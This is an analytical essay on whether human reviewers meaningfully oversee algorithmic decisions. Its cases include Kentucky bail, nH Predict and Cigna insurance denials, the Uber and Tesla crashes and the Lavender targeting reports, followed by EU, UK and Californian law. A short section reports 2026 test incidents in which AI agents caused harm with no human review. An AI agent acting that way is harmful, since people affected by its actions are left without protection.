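Unlike the mock jurors who judged radiologists, judges who set bail have something to lose. If they release a defendant who then commits a crime, the mistake may end up in the news. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used Kentucky court records to ask whether an algorithm's recommendation changes judges' decisions by reducing the consequences they face for this kind of mistake.

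### Bail decisions in Kentucky

Kentucky's algorithm was a checklist that didn't use machine learning. Court officers added up points for things such as pending cases and missed court dates. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*, a score of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. An officer then described the case to a judge by phone, and the judge set bail within a few minutes. The officer could tell the judge the risk level, but not the points behind it.

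In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation about high-risk defendants and did not change the scoring. A judge who disagreed could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

A judge who already knew that a defendant was a moderate risk therefore learned nothing new from the recommendation. If algorithms influence judges only by informing them, the law should have made no difference. But if a recommendation also protects judges from blame, the law should have led them to require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants less often.

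An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. In Albright's model, a judge incurs a penalty for jailing a defendant and another if someone released without bail offends, but none if a defendant pays bail and then offends. Suppose half of all defendants can't pay, the penalty for jailing one is 1, and the penalty for an offence after release without bail is 4. Requiring bail then carries an average penalty of 0.5, so the judge requires it whenever he thinks the chance of an offence is above 12.5%. If the recommendation halves the blame for an offence, that penalty falls from 4 to 2, and he requires bail only when the chance is above 25%. A defendant with a 20% chance of offending is now released without bail, although the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

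Albright analysed about 131,000 decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges released 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterwards, that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, for whom nothing had changed.

Low-risk and high-risk defendants differ in many ways, so Albright also compared people on either side of a cut-off. A defendant with 13 points is much like one with 14, but only the first got the recommendation. The table shows how much being just below each cut-off raised a defendant's chance of avoiding money bail, in percentage points.

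| | Before the law | After the law | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate risk instead of high risk | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low risk instead of moderate risk | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Before the law, judges were already more lenient with defendants just below the upper cut-off, partly because "moderate" sounds better than "high" and partly because fewer of these defendants had felony convictions. Both advantages continued after the law, so the 6.2-point increase is Albright's first estimate of what the recommendation added.

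The lower cut-off helps to correct that estimate. Before the law, officers did not have to mention the risk level, so some judges may have first heard it when the recommendation was introduced. Defendants on both sides of the lower cut-off got the same recommendation, and only the label differed. If the label made a difference of 9.9 points when every judge heard it and 7.9 points before, judges had probably been using it in about 80% of cases. At the upper cut-off, the label could then have made a difference of at most 8.1 points, and the fifth of cases where it was new would account for up to 1.6 of the 6.2 points. That leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation itself, a relative increase of 30 to 40%, since 16% of defendants just above the cut-off avoided money bail.

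The 80% is a rough figure because the data cover less than three months before the law and the 2-point increase could be chance. But Albright also looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. A judge hardly needs an algorithm to see that these people are low risk, yet their chance of avoiding money bail rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

### Why the judges changed

Albright's preferred explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges could expect. Her evidence is mostly anecdotal. In New York City, judges often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill, and critics complained that the bail had not matched the man's risk assessment.

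The bail records also fit other explanations. The recommendation came from the state legislature, and judges may follow it because they think legislatures should set bail policy. Overriding it also took a little effort, because judges had to give a reason. A more cautious abstract of the study, on the website of the Minneapolis Fed, where Albright works, says only that the results are consistent with recommendations changing "the cost of certain decisions", a phrase that covers effort as well as blame.

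Elections provide a different test because they change how closely the public watches a judge but not how accurate an algorithm is. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards. The rates at which defendants reoffended or missed court changed little. This pattern fits fear of blame better than trust in the algorithm, which should not change around an election. However, a judge who wants to look tough before an election would detain more high-risk defendants with or without a recommendation.

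Even if Kentucky judges used the recommendation as cover, it isn't obvious that anyone escaped blame they deserved. The legislature had chosen to recommend release without money bail for groups that included about 90% of defendants, whereas judges had been releasing only 32% of all defendants that way. A cut-off matching the judges' existing practice would have been 4 points instead of 14. A judge who says the law recommended release is pointing to legislators who made part of the decision and can answer for it in public. The cover may also have offset an unfair pressure on judges, who could get into trouble for releasing people but not for jailing them needlessly.

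The judges also often departed from the algorithm's recommendations. Even after an increase of 15 points from 31%, more than half of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants still faced money bail, against the recommendation. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, describes a study in which judges followed another risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and several others in which judges often overrode the recommendations. In one study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they could tell which additional facts mattered. The others gave weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state.

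A brief by the American Constitution Society (2018) concludes that reforms of this kind in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on the number of people in jail. That need not contradict Albright, who counted decisions not to require money bail, because some of the defendants spared bail by the recommendation would have paid it and gone home anyway. The brief also found that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools, so an average can hide both judges who ignore a recommendation and those who hardly ever question it.

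### nH Predict and the length of a stay

Kentucky's records cover every bail decision in the sample, good or bad. The public knows much less about how insurers' reviewers work, and for nH Predict the information comes mainly from journalists and a lawsuit. nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages such care for Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance plans that provide Medicare benefits.

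In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. According to their article, available on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page for the series, an algorithm predicted that she would be ready to leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, concluding that she could return to the apartment where she lived alone. In Marketplace's *When a senior is ill, can an algorithm decide length of care*, Ross said that her family wasn't prepared for the decision, and that patients had no idea an algorithm was involved and no way to question it.

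Walter's insurer was Security Health Plan, not UnitedHealth, so her case shows how one customer used the tool, not how UnitedHealth treated its own members. The match between 16.6 days and the 17th day is also weaker evidence than it looks, because refusals would cluster around the predicted date even if an insurer used the estimate only to decide when to review a patient's care. To tell whether the algorithm decided her case, one would need to know whether a reviewer without the estimate would have let her stay.

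The reports about staff targets are stronger evidence of pressure. According to Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month*, STAT found that naviHealth pressed employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, whether or not Medicare's rules justified a longer stay. Kelly, in *News Briefs*, adds that the reporting drew on internal documents and that employees who missed the targets faced discipline.

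For a projected stay of 16.6 days, 1% is four hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, an employee could let only a few of them stay longer. With 60 patients whose projected stays average 16.6 days, the total allowance is about ten days, so giving one slow-healing patient ten extra days would use it all. In terms of the override threshold, the target imposes a high penalty for departing from the output, even when the employee is right about the patient.

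### The company's reply

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a process in which only physicians, not the nH Predict algorithm, can deny coverage. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but not deny it. Coordinators who can't establish that a stay is medically necessary refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors. The company says these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. A spokesperson quoted in the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* also calls the tool a guide for families and caregivers and says the lawsuit has no merit.

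This reply and the reports about targets could both be true. The memorandum also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates for reviewing a patient's stay, although they have the final say over those dates. At each review, the coordinator either approves more days or sends the case to a physician. A coordinator with a target to meet has a reason to schedule the review close to the predicted date and to refer the case instead of approving a longer stay. The physician might then decide without seeing the algorithm's estimate, even though it would have helped determine which cases he reviews and when.

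How much that matters depends on how carefully the physicians review referrals. There are about 16 coordinators for each medical director, but the memorandum doesn't give the number of referrals or the time spent on each one. A physician who examines every file thoroughly would correct a coordinator's premature referral, but one who mostly confirms referrals would in effect leave the decision to a coordinator who has no formal authority to refuse anyone.

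The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealthcare's rate of denying claims for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But the insurer brought in naviHealth's staff, training and targets together with the tool, so the increase doesn't show the effect of the tool alone, whereas Albright isolated the effect of the recommendation. The company also gave the court evidence that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term hospitals. If denials rose there too, something other than the algorithm must have caused that part of the increase.

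naviHealth had not published any study of how nH Predict performs in practice, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). Without such a study, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers were following good estimates.

### Where the lawsuit stands

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims go ahead. The company's insurance documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about patients' claims for coverage, and the remaining question is whether they did. The case is unusually relevant to human review because the court can examine who, or what, made the decisions without ruling on whether each patient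 needed more care.

*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) bases one proposed calculation of damages on the argument that customers overpaid for their insurance, since they were paying partly for review by people. On this view, the absence of a real reviewer is itself a loss. That loss might be hard to price, but the plaintiffs would not have to prove, patient by patient, that a careful physician would have decided differently.

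In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' judgement. The order also covers evaluations, pay and discipline for care coordinators and medical directors, and the work of the company's internal AI Review Board. UnitedHealth doesn't have to disclose the source code. Elkins did not decide whether nH Predict was making coverage decisions, which the parties can argue about later.

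No court has yet found that the algorithm replaced the physicians. Under the District Court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to ask to represent all the affected patients, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of September 1 allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer, after the company had asked to add a defence based on the "filed rate doctrine", which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The order also moved one of the plaintiffs' deadlines to October and invited both sides to propose further changes to the timetable.

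### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Unlike the dispute at UnitedHealth, which is about who makes the decision, the dispute at Cigna, another large American insurer, is about whether the physicians who signed refusals read anything first. Cigna's PxDx system flags a claim when the test or treatment isn't on the company's list of those accepted for the diagnosis. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used the system to refuse more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that it took about ten seconds to submit 50 refusals at once. According to DistilINFO, a lawsuit alleges that PxDx allowed doctors to deny claims in large batches without reviewing them individually.

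At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. Nobody can open a file and read it in 1.2 seconds. The hypothetical employee has 72 seconds per file, 60 times as long, and might at least notice a doctor's letter on the first page. If ProPublica's figure is right, the doctors lacked the knowledge that a responsible reviewer needs, and the company almost certainly noticed.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for routine, low-cost procedures. It also said that PxDx doesn't deny anyone care because it looks at claims only after patients have been treated. This timing is an important difference from a system that refuses a scan, because a patient whose claim Cigna rejects has already had the test, though she may face a bill.

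None of this shows that the doctors read the claims. If PxDx only applies a fixed rule about which tests go with which diagnoses, reading them might seldom have changed the result. But in that case, whoever wrote the rule is responsible for a bad refusal, and the doctor's signature makes it look as if somebody had exercised medical judgement on the case. This is true whether or not the software counts as AI.

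### The Uber crash in Tempe

The person supervising a self-driving car can't put a decision aside and come back to it, as insurance reviewers in principle can. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and lost track of her previous movement whenever its classification changed. Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The company had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. To avoid false alarms, it had made the software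 wait a second before braking hard.

The Board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, because she had been looking at her phone during the drive. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks and supervising its drivers poorly, and for doing too little about *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers rarely watched the recordings.

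Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020, Arizona charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez resembles a moral crumple zone, but she is a less clear example than the employee with 72 seconds per file. She deserves some blame because she could have put her phone away, and a driver watching the road would have had some chance of braking or steering. But people find it hard to keep watching a machine that rarely needs them, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed her looking down. The company had more time than she did to think about the danger and more ways to reduce it, yet she was the only person prosecuted.

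One reason is that criminal law usually requires proof against a particular defendant. Vasquez's conduct was on video, but Uber's decisions about staffing and software involved many people over many months, and it would have been much harder to show that one of them was criminally negligent. This is the problem of many hands again, and it helped the company without anyone having to argue that the car's behaviour was beyond human control.

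### Dividing the fault between a driver and Tesla

A civil jury can divide fault among the parties. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he drove through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for it. The car hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside it.

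In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible and assigned most of the fault to McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the damages against Tesla as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. The punitive award was nearly five times the other two awards combined.

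Like Vasquez, McGee was distracted by his phone, but in his case a jury also held the company responsible. McGee was a Tesla customer, whereas Vasquez was paid to watch the road. The Miami jurors also heard several weeks of evidence about Tesla's design and marketing and had to put a number on its share of the fault. The court that sentenced Vasquez was not asked to decide Uber's share. The different outcomes therefore don't show that people had simply become harsher on companies in the meantime.

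Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside, and in February 2026 she refused. The company then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July, several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the punitive damages have no legal basis because Tesla did nothing reprehensible and the jury found the driver primarily responsible.

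The first of those reasons is weak, because a driver can be mostly to blame for a crash while the carmaker also deserves punishment for its own conduct. The second reason would be sufficient if it were true, but the jury saw the evidence and disagreed.

Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla owes $42.6 million in compensation, so the limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Its *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page still listed the appeal as pending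 in August 2026, so the division of fault may be overturned.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Reviewers in war may have even less time than insurance doctors would need, and a mistaken strike can't be appealed. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine *+972* on a system called Lavender. Six unnamed intelligence officers told him that it rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly checking whether the target was a man.

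According to the report, the army had examined a sample of the system's choices and found that about 10% were wrong. If that rate applied to the whole list, around 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. Checking that a target is male can catch some errors, because the armed groups' fighters were men, but it can't distinguish a militant from a male relative or a police officer with a similar pattern of communication. More time would not have helped the officer unless he also had other evidence and permission to act on it.

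The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal requirements. The two accounts may partly concern different things, since a requirement to verify each target doesn't establish how long officers spent doing so. But the 20-second figure comes from one anonymous person, and no public inquiry appears to have confirmed his account or the military's, so the figure shouldn't be treated as an average for the whole army.

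If the officers' account is accurate, the person who approved a strike shared responsibility for it with his commanders, who knew the error rate and decided it was acceptable. The commanders would have accepted a measured risk to others and could explain why, so this differs from the case Sparrow worried about, in which nobody is responsible when an autonomous weapon chooses the wrong target. An officer who approved a name in 20 seconds might also deserve more blame than an overworked insurance employee, because he knew a mistake would probably kill someone.

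### When there is no reviewer to blame

In some incidents during tests in 2026, no human reviewed the AI agent's actions before they caused harm. Meta attributed one incident to a partner's misconfiguration, while OpenAI admitted its own part in another involving Australia's Medicare portal. There was no reviewer to blame, so attention turned to the organisations that had set up the tests. If Meta's explanation is right, the harm came from a human mistake that somebody could have prevented, but it is still unclear whether Meta should have checked its partner's settings. OpenAI's admission identifies who should answer questions, although a company can admit its part in an incident without saying which of its decisions were wrong.

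### What never becomes a case

Apart from the bail data, nearly all of this evidence concerns systems that drew attention because something had gone wrong. Nobody sues when a care coordinator ignores an estimate and lets a patient stay another week, and a test driver who brakes in time doesn't make the news. The cases can show that review sometimes fails badly, but not how often it does or whether there would have been fewer victims without a reviewer.

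Appeals are an unreliable measure of how many such refusals are wrong, because the patients who appeal may not be typical. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that patients win more than 90% of their appeals, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals. The other 9,980 refusals could nearly all be right or nearly all be wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high an estimate for all refusals. But patients may also give up because they are ill or have no relatives to help them, and some of them may have had the strongest cases.

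Albright's data avoid this weakness because they include the decisions that nobody complained about, but they don't show motive either. The records give the bail that each judge set but not what the judge and the officer said on the phone. Similarly, a coordinator who refers a patient on the predicted day may fear missing a target, trust the estimate or think that the patient is ready to go home.

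Documents from before a dispute are more useful than the explanations people give afterward, when they have a reason to describe themselves as careful or powerless. If naviHealth's managers praised coordinators for staying close to the algorithm's estimate and disciplined those who did not, the records that the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce should contain evidence of this. If the managers instead told coordinators to ignore the estimate whenever a patient needed more time, those records could support the company's account.

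## Laws that rely on human review, and what critics propose

The patients suing UnitedHealth rely on insurance documents that promised decisions by staff and physicians. In the European Union they would have a more general protection, because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone.

### The word "solely" in Article 22

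If the hypothetical insurer operated in the EU, its lawyer would need to ask five questions about the refused scan:

1. *Does the decision matter enough?* Article 22 covers decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect her "similarly significantly". A refusal to pay for a scan almost certainly qualifies.
2. *Does it rest solely on automated processing?* If so, Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies.
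3. *Does an exception apply?* The decision must be necessary for a contract with the patient, a law must authorise it, or she must have explicitly consented.
4. *Are there safeguards?* Under the contract and consent exceptions, the patient can at least ask for a person to intervene, give her own view and contest the decision.
5. *Does the decision use sensitive data?* Health records are sensitive, so a contract isn't enough. The insurer also needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

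If the employee's approval counts as a human decision, the answer to the second question is no, and Article 22 does not apply. The insurer must still follow the rest of the GDPR, but it no longer needs an exception, and the patient has no right under Article 22 to ask for a person to intervene. Oddly, the patient could have demanded this if the machine had issued the refusal by itself, but cannot because an employee took 72 seconds to approve it.

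In their 2018 guidelines on Article 22, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that a company cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The employee has the authority, but she can't consider all the relevant data in 72 seconds, so on this reading most of her approvals shouldn't count as human involvement.

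The patient would have trouble showing this, though. She gets a letter saying that a member of staff reviewed her claim, but she can't see how long the review took. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, think it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove whether a person really made a decision. They also note that nobody has settled how much human involvement Article 22 requires.

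### What the SCHUFA judgment changed

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) partly closed this loophole in a case about credit scores. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

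That reply could have left OQ with nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA claimed it had made no decision, and a lender generally doesn't know how SCHUFA arrives at a score. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms, this is an accountability gap. It came from how the two companies divided the work, so OQ would have faced it even if the score had been simple arithmetic.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be the "decision". The court reasoned that the term is broad enough to include a score, that nobody disputed that SCHUFA's processing was automated, and that the score affected OQ significantly, because a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It added that if only the lender's final step counted as a decision, companies could get around Article 22 by splitting the work between them.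 The prohibition therefore applies to the score if a lender "draws strongly" on it, and SCHUFA then needs an exception.

Article 22 therefore still applies to a score that a loan officer nearly always follows. The judgment also places duties on the company that produced the score, whereas the punishers in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment mostly blamed whoever acted last.

How far this helps the insurer's patient is uncertain. According to a 2023 commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog, the result rests on the German court's factual finding about how strongly banks rely on the scores. The CJEU also stressed that three parties were involved, whereas the insurer runs its own system and could explain the refusal itself, so the worry about splitting the work doesn't apply in the same way. The judges never had to decide how much a reviewer must do before a decision stops being "solely"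 automated, because no human took part in calculating the score.

Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment more broadly. They take it to mean that a decision is automated if the machine's output was decisive, even if the person who signed it had real power to decide otherwise. This reading fits the judges' interest in what actually determines the outcome, but a later court could confine the ruling to cases like SCHUFA's.

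The phrase "in almost all cases" would also be a poor test of whether a reviewer is doing her job. The employee with 400 files a day overturns five of the system's 20 mistakes, so if she overturns no correct decisions, she follows it in 98.75% of cases. A perfect reviewer who read everything would overturn all 20 and follow it in 95%. Both follow the system in almost all cases, even though the employee reads hardly anything. A court would learn more from records of which documents each reviewer opened and for how long.

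### Attempts to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the current rule as a general ban on fully automated decisions and says the Commission wants to move away from it. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would replace a prohibition with limited exceptions. Under the Commission's text, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

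The change has not become law. An early compromise text from the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their position on 21 October 2026. Neither The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* nor Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists a change to Article 22 in its summary of that position. Negotiations with the European Parliament can start only once Parliament has agreed its own position. The plans were still a proposal in mid-November, when Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026) reported on them, and researchers at the European Trade Union Institute were warning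 that the plans would weaken all workers' data protection rights.

Loosening Article 22 might help reviewers in one way, by removing a reason to employ people whose approval mainly keeps a decision outside the ban on solely automated decisions. An insurer that openly automated its refusals would have no reviewer to blame. A patient who objected would still have the right to ask for a person, but she would have to know about that right and be well enough to use it.

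### What the AI Act requires of each company

Article 22 of the GDPR applies depending on whether a person took part in the decision, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a "high-risk" system effectively. The *provider*, the company that develops or markets the system, must design it to allow this oversight. It must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or identify measures for the *deployer* (the organisation that uses the system) to implement, or do both.

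Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reproduce the full article. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the reviewer to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that something is wrong;
- stay aware that she may rely on it too much;
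- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override what it produces;
- stop it safely, for example with a button.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It may otherwise organise its own staff and resources as it chooses.

Together, the two articles cover much of what Sterz and colleagues think a reviewer needs. The button and the override give her causal power, and understanding the system gives her part of the epistemic access. But neither article sets a workload, so the insurer's patient would have to argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to read a file. The wording doesn't mention time, but that seems a natural reading, since a trained person with full authority still can't find most of the errors in 72 seconds.

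The Act has a more specific rule for systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it. If each catches a quarter of the false matches and their errors are independent, together they catch about 44%. If both miss the same false matches, the second person adds nothing. National or EU law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, though a false match can be especially harmful in those areas.

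The insurer's claims system might not count as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes setting prices and assessing risks for health insurance, and deciding who is eligible for public benefits and healthcare. A system used only to decide a private insurer's claims doesn't clearly fall into either category.

A system on the list can also be exempt if it poses no significant risk, and human review can help it qualify. One of the exception's conditions covers a system that looks for patterns in earlier decisions and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that providers judge for themselves whether they qualify, and that people may follow a system too closely even when it is only meant to support them. However, the exception never applies to systems that profile people, and most systems for judging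 individual applicants do.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses on the list, but the part of the Digital Omnibus that deals with AI postponed them. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that the member states' representatives confirmed the deal in May 2026, and its final adoption followed on 29 June. The new dates are:

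- 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Clubic's interview with an EDRi campaigner, *On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent*, confirms that this part of the package is already in force. Employers and banks have therefore gained 16 months in which Article 22 is the main EU rule on whether a person must take part in their decisions.

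### Why awareness of automation bias is hard to enforce

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. It makes the provider responsible for enabling the reviewer to "remain aware" of automation bias. A provider could treat this as a duty to display a notice, which alone probably does little. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one, even though the researchers had warned them about it. If the employee spent five seconds reading a warning on each of her 400 daily files, she would have 33 fewer minutes a day to review them.

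The provider also doesn't control many of the causes. It designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer gets, how long her shifts are, and how noisy her office is. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers should share the duty, because Article 26 requires reviewers to have competence and training, and a court should read it together with Article 14. They call this reading possible and plausible, so the insurer could still argue against it.

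A regulator can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, for failing in this duty, so the company will contest the fine. Awareness is hard to prove because it is a state of mind, and one wrong approval is weak evidence, since careful people also make mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier expect a court to rely on experts, who could check what the provider told reviewers and look at time stamps for signs that they weren't paying attention. The time stamps would be strong evidence against the insurer because they would show that the employee couldn't have read the files, but they wouldn't show whether she also trusted the machine too much.

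Experts may also disagree about whether the approved output was wrong. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from an earlier paper, the provider of a hiring system treats its choices as fair if the selection rate for women is at least 80% of the rate for men. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. A reviewer who approves this result may have missed the shortfall, or may have noticed it and judged the process fair. That judgment could be reasonable, because with so few candidates, one more invitation to a woman would make the two rates equal. EU discrimination law also doesn't require her to apply the provider's 80% rule.

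Naming only this bias could also lead people to rely too little on the system. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider worried about Article 14 has a reason to encourage reviewers to override the system, even when its output is correct. This may suit a legislator who thinks human mistakes are more acceptable than machine mistakes, but it doesn't help an applicant whom a prejudiced reviewer rejects against the system's advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards under the Act should refer to the current state of research, so that companies would have to use measures that work and replace those that don't.

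### British and American tests

British lawmakers have tried to write the missing test into the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if it had no *meaningful* human involvement. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling. The Act also largely confines the old prohibition on solely automated decisions to those that use sensitive data. A company may automate most other important decisions if it tells people about them and lets them respond, ask for a person to intervene and contest the result. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so a future government could tighten or weaken the test.

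California has more detailed rules. Under privacy regulations that the state finalised in 2025, a person counts as involved in a decision only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A state law on health insurance requires a licensed physician or other qualified professional to decide whether care is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own medical history.

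In September 2026, California also banned employers from using AI alone to fire people. How much such a ban helps workers depends on what a manager must do before signing a dismissal. A bill the governor vetoed in 2025 would have required a human reviewer to gather and consider other relevant information when an employer relied mainly on an automated system. That would help workers more than requiring only a signature, because a manager who sees only the system's output has little basis for disagreeing with it.

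The table applies these tests to the employee with 72 seconds per file, ignoring the question of which rules would cover her employer.

| Rule | What the reviewer needs or must do | Would her review pass? |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Authority and competence to change the decision; consider all relevant data | Probably not |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Understand and be able to override the system; have competence, training, authority and support | Unclear |
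| UK Act of 2025 | Be meaningfully involved | Unclear |
| California's privacy regulations | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and be able to change the decision | Probably not |
| California's health insurance law | Be a qualified professional; consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history | No, for most files |

California's insurance law gives the clearest answer because it lists what the reviewer must consider. In the hypothetical case, the doctor's letter would have exposed the mistake, and a reviewer who skipped it would have broken a specific rule. But none of these rules sets a minimum time per file. An insurer could still set a pace too fast for its physicians to read everything, require them to certify that they had, and then blame them for signing.

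### Who pays

Liability law can compensate a patient for a lasting injury without settling who is to blame. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in early 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

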